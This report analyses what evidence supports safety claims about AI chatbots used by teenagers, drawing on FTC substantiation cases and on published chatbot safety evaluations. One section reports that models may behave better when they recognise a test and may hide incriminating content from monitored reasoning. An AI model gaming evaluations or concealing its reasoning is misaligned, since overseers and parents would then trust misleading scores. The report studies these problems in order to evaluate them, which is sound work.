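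POM also argued that the FTC had violated its First Amendment right to free speech. The court ruled that the amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, so POM remained liable for those it had run. But the order covering future advertisements could also block true claims, so the FTC had to show a "reasonable fit" between the restriction and the goal of preventing deception.

The court found that requiring one trial met that test but that requiring two for every disease claim did not. Under the two-trial rule, POM would have had to keep quiet or call the evidence inconclusive even if a single large trial, supported by other research, had convinced every expert in the field. The FTC's own experts had asked for two trials only for the heart claims. The court therefore cut the requirement to one trial but left the FTC free to require two where it could justify them.

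A regulator that ordered AI developers to run a fixed number of trials before making any safety claim could lose for the same reason. It would do better to use expert testimony to show what evidence each claim requires. The developer could not expect a court to reweigh that testimony, since the judges in both POM and Firestone deferred to the FTC's factual findings.

### Lumosity and claims about software

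The FTC has also required trials for software. Lumos Labs sold Lumosity, a subscription to about forty "brain training" games. The FTC alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) that the company promised better performance at school and work, protection against dementia, and relief from the mental effects of conditions such as stroke. Lumos had bought hundreds of search keywords, including variations on "dementia" and "Alzheimer's disease".

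Its website cited some large school studies, but also a study of 18 girls with Turner syndrome, a genetic disorder, and one of 16 older people with mild cognitive impairment. The older people had improved on a test of visual attention, which is very different from avoiding dementia. Brill (2016), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Julie Brill*, warned companies not to imply that improvement in a game carries over to real life. The 2022 guidance gives a similar example, in which software improves scores on three laboratory memory tasks but the advertisement shows a man trying to remember where he left his keys.

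Lumos settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) set two levels of proof. For claims about school, work, athletics, ageing or illness, Lumos needs randomised human trials of the product itself, blinded as far as practicable. For claims about other benefits, it needs competent and reliable scientific evidence, which need not come from such trials. The court entered a $50 million judgment but suspended the remainder once Lumos paid $2 million. The FTC cited the company's financial condition as the reason.

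### Why a claim of low risk needs different evidence

POM and Lumos both claimed that their products benefited people, and a trial suits that kind of claim. Suppose a developer says that its assistant "reduces anxiety" in teenagers. Researchers can give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare anxiety scores after eight weeks. If the true improvement is half a standard deviation, usually called a medium effect, a study with 63 teenagers in each half has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. The study can be this small because every participant has an anxiety score that can rise or fall.

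Serious harm is rare, so a trial needs many participants to detect an increase in it. Suppose one teenager in 1,000 would come to serious harm during the study without the assistant, and the assistant doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the trial would need about 23,500 teenagers in each of its two groups. The anxiety trial would be almost useless for detecting serious harm. Even if the assistant seriously harmed one user in a hundred, there would be a 53% chance that none of the trial's 63 users came to harm.

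A small study will probably find no significant difference, which prevents a company from claiming a benefit but lets it advertise the result as evidence of safety. A rule that required only trials would therefore reward weak studies of safety. To prevent this, the developer should state in advance the largest increase in risk it considers acceptable, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Ruling out a doubling of a one-in-1,000 risk would still take well over 10,000 teenagers in each group, even if the assistant did no harm.

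The averages in a trial can also hide the people who matter most. An assistant might calm most of its users but encourage a few to hurt themselves. The trial could then support the claim that the assistant reduces anxiety, even though the assistant isn't safe.

Evidence about rare failures has to come mainly from sources other than trials. A developer can run very large numbers of test conversations focused on dangerous situations, monitor real use after release, and investigate individual incidents. However, tests measure replies rather than injuries, and monitoring misses harms that nobody reports. Trials remain useful for more common harms, such as lost sleep or growing loneliness, which may appear among a few hundred users.

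This requirement may well make "safe for teenagers" impossible to support when a new kind of product launches, because some of the evidence can only come from real use. But the substantiation rule limits what a company may claim, and does not by itself stop the company from releasing the product. The developer can launch with narrower claims, collect evidence for a year, and make the broader claim if the results justify it.

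### A scale of claims and proof

The scale below ranks safety claims about AI assistants from the one that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most. No regulator has published such a scale. This one is an inference from the Pfizer factors, the guidance and the cases above, and a court might set different requirements.

| Claim | Proof it calls for |
|---|---|
| "Has parental controls" | A demonstration that the controls exist and work in the current version, on every device the company supports |
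| "Alerts parents to signs of self-harm" | Tests of the whole system, showing how many real warning signs it misses, how often it raises false alarms, and how quickly alerts arrive |
| "Reduces exposure to harmful content" | A comparison of the finished teen product with the adult one, in short and long conversations, showing a reduction large enough to matter |
| "Tested by experts in teen safety" | The tests that the wording suggests, by qualified people, on the current product, with results that support the impression of safety |
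| "Safe for teenagers" | Large-scale tests for rare failures, studies of teenagers over months, and monitoring of real use, all judged against a level of risk stated in advance |
| "Safe for teenagers in crisis" | All the evidence in the row above, gathered for teenagers in crisis, plus clinicians' review of the replies and a study of what happened to the users afterwards |

A company can gather most of the evidence for the first four claims by testing the product before launch. The last two claims are about what happens to teenagers, so product tests alone cannot support them. Changing a claim's wording can also move it down the table. If a company adds "safe" to a page about parental controls, it needs the evidence in the fifth row, however well the controls work.

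The final claim needs the most careful evidence because a teenager who believes it may turn to the assistant instead of a crisis line. Yet a trial would need fewer participants than one in the general population, because serious harm is more common among people in crisis. If 5% of participants would harm themselves during the study without the assistant, a trial with about 430 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers could not ethically leave the comparison group without help, so they would have to compare usual care alone with usual care plus the assistant. This comparison would not show whether the assistant is safe for a teenager who has no other help. A company without such a study could still advertise that its assistant "shows a crisis line number when a user mentions suicide", if tests had shown that it does so reliably.

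## What regulators found missing in earlier cases about AI products

In 2024 and 2025, American regulators settled with several companies over claims about AI products. The products included an anonymous messaging app, a weapons scanner for schools, face recognition software, a detector of AI-written text and a tool that summarises hospital records. None was a general-purpose assistant, and most did one narrow job, which is far easier to test than open-ended conversation. The regulators still alleged that the advertising went well beyond the evidence.

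Most of these settlements were consent orders, in which a company accepts binding restrictions, usually without admitting that it broke the law. A settlement binds only its parties and sets no precedent, so another company accused of the same fault could dispute both the facts and the legal standard. Much of what follows is allegation, because no court weighed the evidence in these cases. The orders are useful to a reviewer mainly because regulators had to specify what evidence an AI company should hold.

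### Good results from the wrong test

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a detector that it said could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. It said the detector could recognise text from systems including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not tested the underlying model on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it free online.

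The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Workado advertised the score for academic text to marketers, who mostly write blog posts and sales copy. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

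In its press release, the FTC confused these last two figures. It gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, although accuracy also counts the human texts that a detector classifies correctly. If half the texts in the students' test were human, and both figures come from the same version of the model, it must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. So the detector would rarely have flagged human writing as AI-written, but it was little better than a coin toss for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would be caught. A chatbot's overall pass rate may likewise reveal little about its replies to suicidal teenagers if few of the test messages came from people in crisis.

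Evolv, a Massachusetts company, had a test of its Evolv Express scanners, but the test did not support its advertising. More than 800 American schools used the scanners. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised them as able to detect all weapons without flagging harmless belongings, and as cutting labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

A sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did relatively well, but withheld a 52-page report on the same test. The tech firm IPVM published the longer version in 2022, after receiving it by mistake in response to a public records request. It showed that the scanner caught most guns but only 58% of knives. The testers also recommended "full-transparency to potential customers", according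 to the consumer group Truth in Advertising.

Evolv's marketing called the testers "a trusted, fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that the FTC also disputed this description. The agency alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. AI developers also advertise that outside experts have tested their models. A reviewer should ask who chose the test, who paid for it and who could edit the results, because "independent" is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

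A stadium is also a poor stand-in for a school, because students arrive with laptops, binders and water bottles, all of which the FTC alleged the scanners flagged. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half of 1,000 arriving students set off false alarms, staff have to do 500 extra searches before the first lesson, which eliminates the promised saving in labour.

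A school has to choose one setting, so Evolv's figures for detection and false alarms need to come from the same setting. Evolv could perhaps have supported a claim about each at a different setting. The same requirement applies to a chatbot that alerts parents to signs of self-harm. If it sends an alert for every sad message, it will miss very little, but parents will soon stop reading the alerts.

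*Federal Trade Commission claims company that provided weapons detection technology to schools*, an article on the news site Tennessee Firefly, reported Evolv's reply that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology and had not sought money. The settlement required no payment, but the claim about effectiveness is harder to accept because, by Ferguson's account, the FTC alleged that the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

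The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) let schools cancel scanner contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had first tried the scanner for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or added units after 45 days of use, presumably because they had already seen how it performed. Commissioner Ferguson supported the right to cancel but said it was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority, and Commissioner Holyoak dissented from that part of the order.

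### Claims with no test behind them

IntelliVision sold face recognition software that its parent company built into home security products, letting residents get in by scanning their faces. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces and promised that a photo or video could not fool it. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had no testing to support its claims about bias and accuracy. The FTC also alleged that the company's tests of whether images could fool the software were too weak to support such an absolute promise, and that it had not compared the results across demographic groups.

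Outside evidence contradicted IntelliVision's advertising. The company had submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that compares face recognition systems. NIST's published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the company's algorithms were not among NIST's 100 best at recognising the same person in two images. The company had also advertised that it trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

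The variants matter for testing as well as training. Testing a system on a thousand altered images of one face reveals little about how it handles a thousand different people. Chatbot developers can make the same mistake by having a model rewrite fifty test messages into ten thousand. The larger number looks more impressive in an advertisement, but any type of conversation missing from the original fifty will probably be missing from the ten thousand.

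NGL Labs made a claim much closer to those chatbot companies make. Its app let people send anonymous messages to its users, many of them teenagers. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office sued NGL and two of its founders, alleging among other things that they falsely claimed AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying and other harmful messages. The company had described the moderation as "world class" and the app as a "safe space for teens".

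According to the law firm Perkins Coie, bullying and sexually explicit messages got past NGL's filter, and the company knew this from users, parents and the press. The case therefore involves both a missing test and known failures. Evidence that reasonably supports a safety claim at launch may become inadequate as complaints arrive, because a company needs support for the claim each time it repeats it. A chatbot developer that receives credible reports of its assistant encouraging self-harm cannot keep relying on a test it ran before those reports.

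NGL and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. In a post for businesses, the FTC (2024) called the ban "particularly notable". But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the order requires only a neutral age gate, which asks users how old they are without steering them toward an answer. A fifteen-year-old can still get past the gate by entering a false birth date.

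The ban also rested on allegations beyond the moderation claim. The authorities accused NGL of marketing anonymous messaging to minors while knowing that it caused them substantial injury, a charge of unfairness rather than deception. They also alleged violations of children's privacy law and online subscription rules. An AI developer whose only fault was an unsupported safety claim could reasonably argue that a ban on serving teenagers went too far.

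### Words and numbers without a definition

IntelliVision claimed "zero gender or racial bias" but never explained what it meant by bias, a problem that more testing could not have solved. A buyer might think the claim means that the software makes each kind of error equally often for every group. For a door lock, those errors are letting in a stranger and shutting out a resident. Other people use "bias" to mean discriminatory intent, or a developer's failure to take care over the training data. In a separate statement on the case, Ferguson declined to choose between such definitions and described the question as open to philosophical and political dispute.

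Ferguson concluded that IntelliVision had to support every reasonable meaning of its claim because it had not said which one it intended. One reasonable meaning was that the software's error rates were equal, which they were not. This was one commissioner's view in a settled case, but Ferguson based it on the FTC's existing policy statements and now chairs the agency. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that leaves "safe" undefined.

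In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a product that summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 without defining it. A hallucination is something that an AI system makes up. The attorney general alleged that the advertised rates were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about how accurate and safe the product was. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately, and paid no penalty.

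A hospital can't tell much from the advertised rate unless it knows what Pieces was counting. At a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year, a rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries means about one severe error a year. If the rate is per 100,000 sentences and each summary has twenty sentences, it means about twenty. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe, and on whether it includes errors that a doctor corrected before anyone acted on them.

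Even if every definition were settled, the company would have to examine about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors before it could be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors was below one in 100,000.

A chatbot developer might similarly advertise "fewer than one harmful reply in 10,000". If harmful replies occur independently at a rate of one in 10,000, a teenager has about a 2% chance of receiving at least one in a 200-reply conversation. Parents would probably react very differently if the developer described the same risk as "one conversation in fifty".

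The Texas settlement dealt with the problem mostly through disclosure. For five years, if Pieces advertises a figure of this kind, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about any known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Disclosure suits hospitals, which employ people who can question a method. Parents would get much less from a paragraph on how a developer calculated its rate of harmful replies.

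### How the orders define adequate testing

The most direct definition comes from the IntelliVision case. The FTC's order allows the company to make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing" when it makes them. As in the FTC staff's health guidance, qualified people must have done the testing objectively, and experts must generally accept it "to yield accurate and reliable results". The FTC received no public comments on the order and made it final by a 5-0 vote in January 2025. The order lasts at least 20 years.

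The Evolv and Workado orders allow a wider range of support, namely "tests, analyses, research, studies, or other evidence", judged by much the same criteria. Both orders require the company to consider its evidence "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so neither company can pick out one favourable result. Under that rule, Workado could not have advertised 98.3% while ignoring the students' other scores.

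The FTC went further in its order against Workado. It required the evidence to be scientific where professional expertise calls for it. It also required evidence sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", which Workado must have whenever it makes or repeats a claim. The word "timeliness" does not appear in the equivalent part of the Evolv order. Timeliness would matter a great deal for an AI assistant, because the developer may replace the model several times while keeping the same slogan on its website.

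These definitions describe who should do the testing and how, but set no pass mark or minimum number of tests. They also depend on the profession having accepted methods. Such methods exist for face recognition, where NIST has run comparative tests for years, but not yet for chatbots used by teenagers. The same wording in an order against a chatbot developer would therefore leave the choice of test open to dispute.

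The record-keeping terms are more concrete, and a reviewer could use them almost unchanged as a list of questions. Workado must keep its test data, records of where the data came from, and its reasons for choosing its methods and metrics. It must document the steps it took to keep training material out of the test, since a model may do well on examples it was trained on. It must also keep its statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which are tables that count each type of correct and incorrect answer and would have made the gap between 74.5% and 53.2% easy to see.

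The order also covers documents on why the test data are appropriate "given the expected use cases". Many developers would find this the hardest question on the list. If an assistant is advertised to teenagers, its developer might have to explain why short messages written by adults represent what teenagers type late at night, after weeks of conversation.

Both the Workado and IntelliVision orders require the company to keep unfavourable evidence too, including consumer complaints that call a claim into question. The company must keep this evidence for five years after it last uses the claim. IntelliVision must also record how many different people appear in its test images, which would show whether a large test used only a few faces.

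Neither company has to use an outside tester. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The agency replied that substantiation "can include independent testing" but that the proposed order already adequately addressed the conduct. That reply is easier to defend for a writing tool than for a product that suicidal teenagers use. But Evolv's dealings with its testers suggest that an outside test adds little if the company can shape the report.

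Two more FTC orders from 2025 extend the requirement to other kinds of claims. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. The order bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. By the same reasoning, a company that called its chatbot "as good as a therapist" would have to compare it with therapists, and a high score on a safety test would not be enough.

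The other order concerns accessiBe, which said its automated tool could make any website meet the main international guidelines for access by people with disabilities. The order covers claims that the tool can make a website compliant and claims that it can keep one compliant over time. Websites change, so a test on the day of installation cannot support a promise of continuing compliance. The company agreed to pay $1 million. The FTC had also accused it of presenting articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its links to the writers.

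### The cases that followed in 2026

In 2026, the FTC continued to settle cases involving claims about AI. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* resolved a February 2025 suit against Growth Cave, which sold programmes for making money online. The agency had accused the company of making false promises about income, and the company's sales pitch included software that would supposedly use AI to do much of the work.

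In the spring the FTC proposed consent orders with CMG Media Corporation, which does business as Cox Media Group, and a smaller firm, MindSift. PolicyRisk's *AI Content Firm Settles FTC Claims* lists both orders and gives 29 June 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the MindSift order. Both companies drew press attention in 2023 for advertising that they could target customers using conversations picked up by phones and other devices.

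Neither Growth Cave nor Cox marketed a product as safe for vulnerable people, so these cases are weak evidence of how the FTC would treat such a claim. They do suggest that the FTC remained interested in false claims about AI after the administration changed in January 2025, even though it reopened and set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. The voting record also supports this. Ferguson voted for the complaints against Evolv and IntelliVision under a Democratic chair, and the FTC issued the Workado order after he became chair.

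## Judging whether model evaluations support the claim

There is no accepted test for chatbots that vulnerable people use, so developers mostly design their own. A score means little to a reviewer who does not know the method. Decisions about who plays the user, what counts as a failure and which version of the product to test can turn a poor result into a good one without any change to the model.

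### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluation begins with scenarios in which an assistant could do harm. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to write 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. Each clinician described a teenager's circumstances, wrote an opening message and listed what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that the case sounded realistic. The researchers turned the scenarios into 983 versions that differ in how the teenager behaves. For example, when the chatbot suggests telling a parent, the teenager agrees in one version and refuses in another.

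The tester then decides how long each conversation lasts and who plays the user. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one message and scores one reply. In a multi-turn test, a person or another language model has to write the user's replies as the conversation develops. Mock and colleagues had a model play the teenager for up to 20 exchanges and instructed it to write short, casual messages.

The scoring rule defines what counts as a failure. SAFE-Teen has 22 criteria, including whether the chatbot responds to hints of suicidal thoughts, whether it diagnoses a disorder and whether it encourages emotional dependence. A grader decides which criteria apply to a conversation and marks each as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, too many for clinicians to read, so they used a language model as the grader after comparing its marks with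 clinicians' on 30 conversations.

Finally, the tester turns the marks into a pass rate and has to choose whether to count replies or whole conversations. If an assistant passes on 97% of replies and failures occur independently, about 54% of its 20-reply conversations will contain no failures, and the developer could truthfully report either figure.

Under Mock and colleagues' strict rule, a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. By that count, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time when they had no instructions about the user's age. When the researchers compared individual versions, the failure rates were 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

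### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the update with the August version in three areas, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each. The table shows how often an automated grader judged the replies compliant with OpenAI's rules.

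| Area | Users showing possible signs in a given week | August version | October version | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% (psychosis or mania) | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Even 0.15% of users is 1,500 people in every million. OpenAI cautions that small differences in method can change these estimates significantly. The estimates also cover users in general, so they do not show how common such conversations are among teenagers.

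The last column comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures can't be used to check the automated comparison with the August version. The figures are also relative, so they don't show how often undesired replies still occur, which would matter to a parent. A 39% drop could mean that undesired replies fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%.

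OpenAI now also publishes tests for users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult examples derived from real use. Astra did better in all six categories, which include self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance and sexual content. OpenAI warns that the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in typical use, and that readers should generally not compare them with scores in older cards.

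Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, requires users of its consumer website, claude.ai, to be 18 or over. Its tests therefore bear mainly on adults in distress. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer conversations. An older model, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2% and 56%. The two models scored almost the same on single messages, although Opus 4.5 did far better in longer conversations.

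Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for the model alone and with the written instructions that claude.ai adds.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Model alone | With claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, single messages | 99.9% | 99.98% |
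| Child safety, whole conversations | 84% | 100% |
| Disordered eating, single messages | 95.7% | 99.4% |

Anthropic's models scored 86% on long conversations about suicide in December and 60% in September, but Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. A June 2026 card provides better evidence of a decline. In it, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in how its new models discussed suicide and self-harm, and said it had largely dealt with them by changing claude.ai's instructions.

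### What independent testers find

Outside tests have had more mixed results. In a risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. Such moments are the most dangerous, and the ones developers test most. Despite these results, the group recommended that teenagers not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support, because it concluded that a general assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to send someone to a person who can help.

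*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants through their public interfaces. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI, had a model play six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, each either thinking about suicide or planning it. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

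The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general assistants 5.0. These behaviours included giving methods of self-harm, validating harmful beliefs and discouraging human contact. But the general assistants varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about as many as the better companion apps, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Even for those two, nearly half the conversations contained at least one harmful behaviour.

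Mock and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell a chatbot that it is talking to a teenager. They wrote instructions based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18 and gave them to all 18 chatbots. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. Failures on romantic and sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, the same as without the instructions.

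Other researchers have built similar tests. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study cited by Mock and colleagues, Clark compared how well therapy bots set limits with distressed adolescents. KORA, an open benchmark of 781 items, covers children aged 7 to 17. The tests differ in users, scenarios and scoring rules, so a reviewer should not expect their failure rates to match. It is more informative when several tests reveal the same weakness in the same product.

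### Whether the test measures what the company claims

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The "child safety" results that Anthropic describes mostly concern whether Claude refuses to help adults who want to abuse or exploit children. A parent who reads that Claude passed over 99% of these tests might be misled by the name into thinking that Anthropic had checked how Claude talks to children. The tests are important, but they provide almost no evidence that an assistant is suitable for a thirteen-year-old.

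The scoring rule may also be narrower than the claim. The October 2025 tests mainly measured whether a reply avoided content that OpenAI prohibits. An assistant could pass such a test with a bland reply that misses a child's hint about suicide. SAFE-Teen counts such a reply as a failure, because its criteria include steps a chatbot should take, such as asking about immediate danger.

Partial passes can hide the same problem. With the teen instructions, failures on emotional dependence in SAFE-Teen fell from 54% to 15%, but partial passes rose from 42% to 67% and full passes only from about 4% to 18%. A company could use these results to say that chatbots encourage dependence less often, but not that they usually handle it well.

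A test that measures whether a chatbot recognises a risk may not show whether its reply is safe. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots write before they answer. The grader failed 66% of replies when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but did not plan every step the situation required, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned what to do.

In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking its grants, Anthropic asks for a precise statement of what counts as a pass and why it matters. It also asks testers to measure needless refusals along with harmful replies. Otherwise an assistant that refused to discuss sadness at all would get a perfect score, even though it would give a lonely teenager no help.

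Some safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. A more capable model follows long instructions better and misreads fewer questions, so it may score higher even if its developer did no extra work on safety. To check for this, a reviewer can compare many models' scores on the safety test with their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. If the two rank the models in almost the same order, the safety test adds little information. A developer that advertises its score as the result of special protections then needs other evidence.

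But a score can track ability and still be useful. Understanding a veiled remark about suicide takes skill with language, and a model with more of that skill may actually be safer. Not all the results above follow ability, either. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most capable model so far, yet on its own the model refused or safely redirected 94.7% of harmful single requests, compared with 96.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The reviewer should check whether scores follow ability on each test instead of assuming they do.

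### How closely the test resembles real conversations

Mock and colleagues asked four clinicians to rate how realistically their model simulates teenagers. In 12 ratings, the clinicians called it "very realistic" seven times and "mostly realistic" five times. No teenagers checked the messages. Clinicians meet teenagers who have reached treatment, and those patients may write differently from a boy who has told nobody how he feels. Liao and colleagues adapted their characters to Singapore, including its local variety of English, so their results may not apply to American teenagers.

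Teenagers also argue with refusals, and in SAFE-Teen, a chatbot that had refused a request was more likely to comply when the teenager kept pressing. Without the teen instructions, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on helping with substance misuse and by 11.8 points on diagnosing mental health conditions. A test in which every user accepts the first refusal would miss this.

Protections can weaken as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers found that its September model sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn". OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That is encouraging, but a reviewer would need to know how long those conversations were. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their trial conversations had stopped changing much by about turn 15. But a teenager can send 20 messages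 in one evening, then return the next day to an assistant that remembers them. OpenAI itself says that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

Many developers deliberately test their models on hard cases. OpenAI described its pre-release tests for GPT-5.1 as closer to a "worst case", typically using very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. Anthropic ran a similar stress test in December 2025, having Claude take over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Hard cases help distinguish safer models from less safe ones, which an easy test that every model passes cannot do, but the scores may make a product look worse than it is in everyday use.

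But selecting cases where an earlier model failed can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of messages, and a tester keeps only the messages that the old model got wrong. The old model scores 0% on that set and the new one scores about 90%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI built some of its benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, so part of a new model's gain could come from this effect. The reviewer should ask for a comparison on new cases chosen without looking at either model's replies.

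A developer can also test only for dangers it already knows about. Independent clinicians may think of others, which is a good reason to prefer scenarios written before anyone has seen how the product behaves.

### Errors by human and automated graders

Clinicians often disagree about what a good reply looks like. In OpenAI's October 2025 review, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" agreement. How good that is depends on how many replies were desirable. If 80% were, two clinicians who rated replies at random in that proportion would still agree 68% of the time.

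Disagreement among experts limits how much a small difference between two scores can mean. If experts disagree about roughly one reply in four, a rise in compliance from 91% to 93% may only show that the new model's style suits the grader better. A jump from 27% to 92% is much too large for this kind of disagreement to explain.

An automated grader can make its own errors, and the developer's accuracy figure may not cover the decisions that matter. The grader in SAFE-Teen, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the items where they had a majority view. But most of those items were only about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Only 58 items were about whether the reply was good, and on those agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

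Grading errors are most damaging when a company claims a very low failure rate. If an assistant fails on 3% of replies and its grader misjudges 3%, there could be as many grading errors as failures. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of the replies the grader passed as well as those it failed, since harmful replies marked as safe would otherwise be missed.

Anthropic's guidance also warns against letting a model grade itself or a related model, which may share its blind spots. Both independent studies carry some of this risk. Mock and colleagues used a Claude model to grade chatbots that included Claude, and Liao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions in Liao and colleagues' scoring rules and mostly agreed with them. Their agreement supports the wording of the rules, but someone still has to check that the grader applied them correctly.

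### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when a conversation shows signs of being a test. For example, a simulated teenager might disclose details too neatly, or the scenario might resemble one from the model's training. If the model then responds more carefully than usual, its score will overstate how well it behaves with real teenagers.

OpenAI examines the reasoning that Astra writes before it answers. It counts how often the model considers how it will be graded or monitored, and checks whether the model acts on those thoughts in a way that would undermine the result. OpenAI lists the model's awareness of tests among the limits on what its alignment evaluations can show. Those evaluations mostly test whether Astra stays within its permissions, so they are not direct evidence that it treats simulated teenagers differently from real ones.

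The absence of such remarks is only weakly reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. A better check is to compare the model's replies in the test with its replies in similar real conversations that users have agreed to share with the developer. A large gap would suggest that the test conversations are unrealistic or that the model recognises them, and either would weaken the score as evidence.

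### A tested model and an advertised product

The 34-point difference in Anthropic's test of conversations about suicide comes from the instructions that claude.ai adds. The 94% would be the relevant figure if Anthropic advertised claude.ai, but neither figure would describe a companion chatbot that another company built on the same model with its own instructions. Anthropic also added wording to claude.ai before the launch, after its experts saw the model imply that self-harm can be an effective way to cope. A company that uses the model directly does not automatically get that wording.

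One product name can also cover several models. In a late 2025 comparison, OpenAI gave the "instant" version of GPT-5.1 a score of 88.3% on mental health and the "thinking" version 68.4%. If an advertisement mentions only "GPT-5.1", its claim applies to both versions, so the higher score alone cannot support it.

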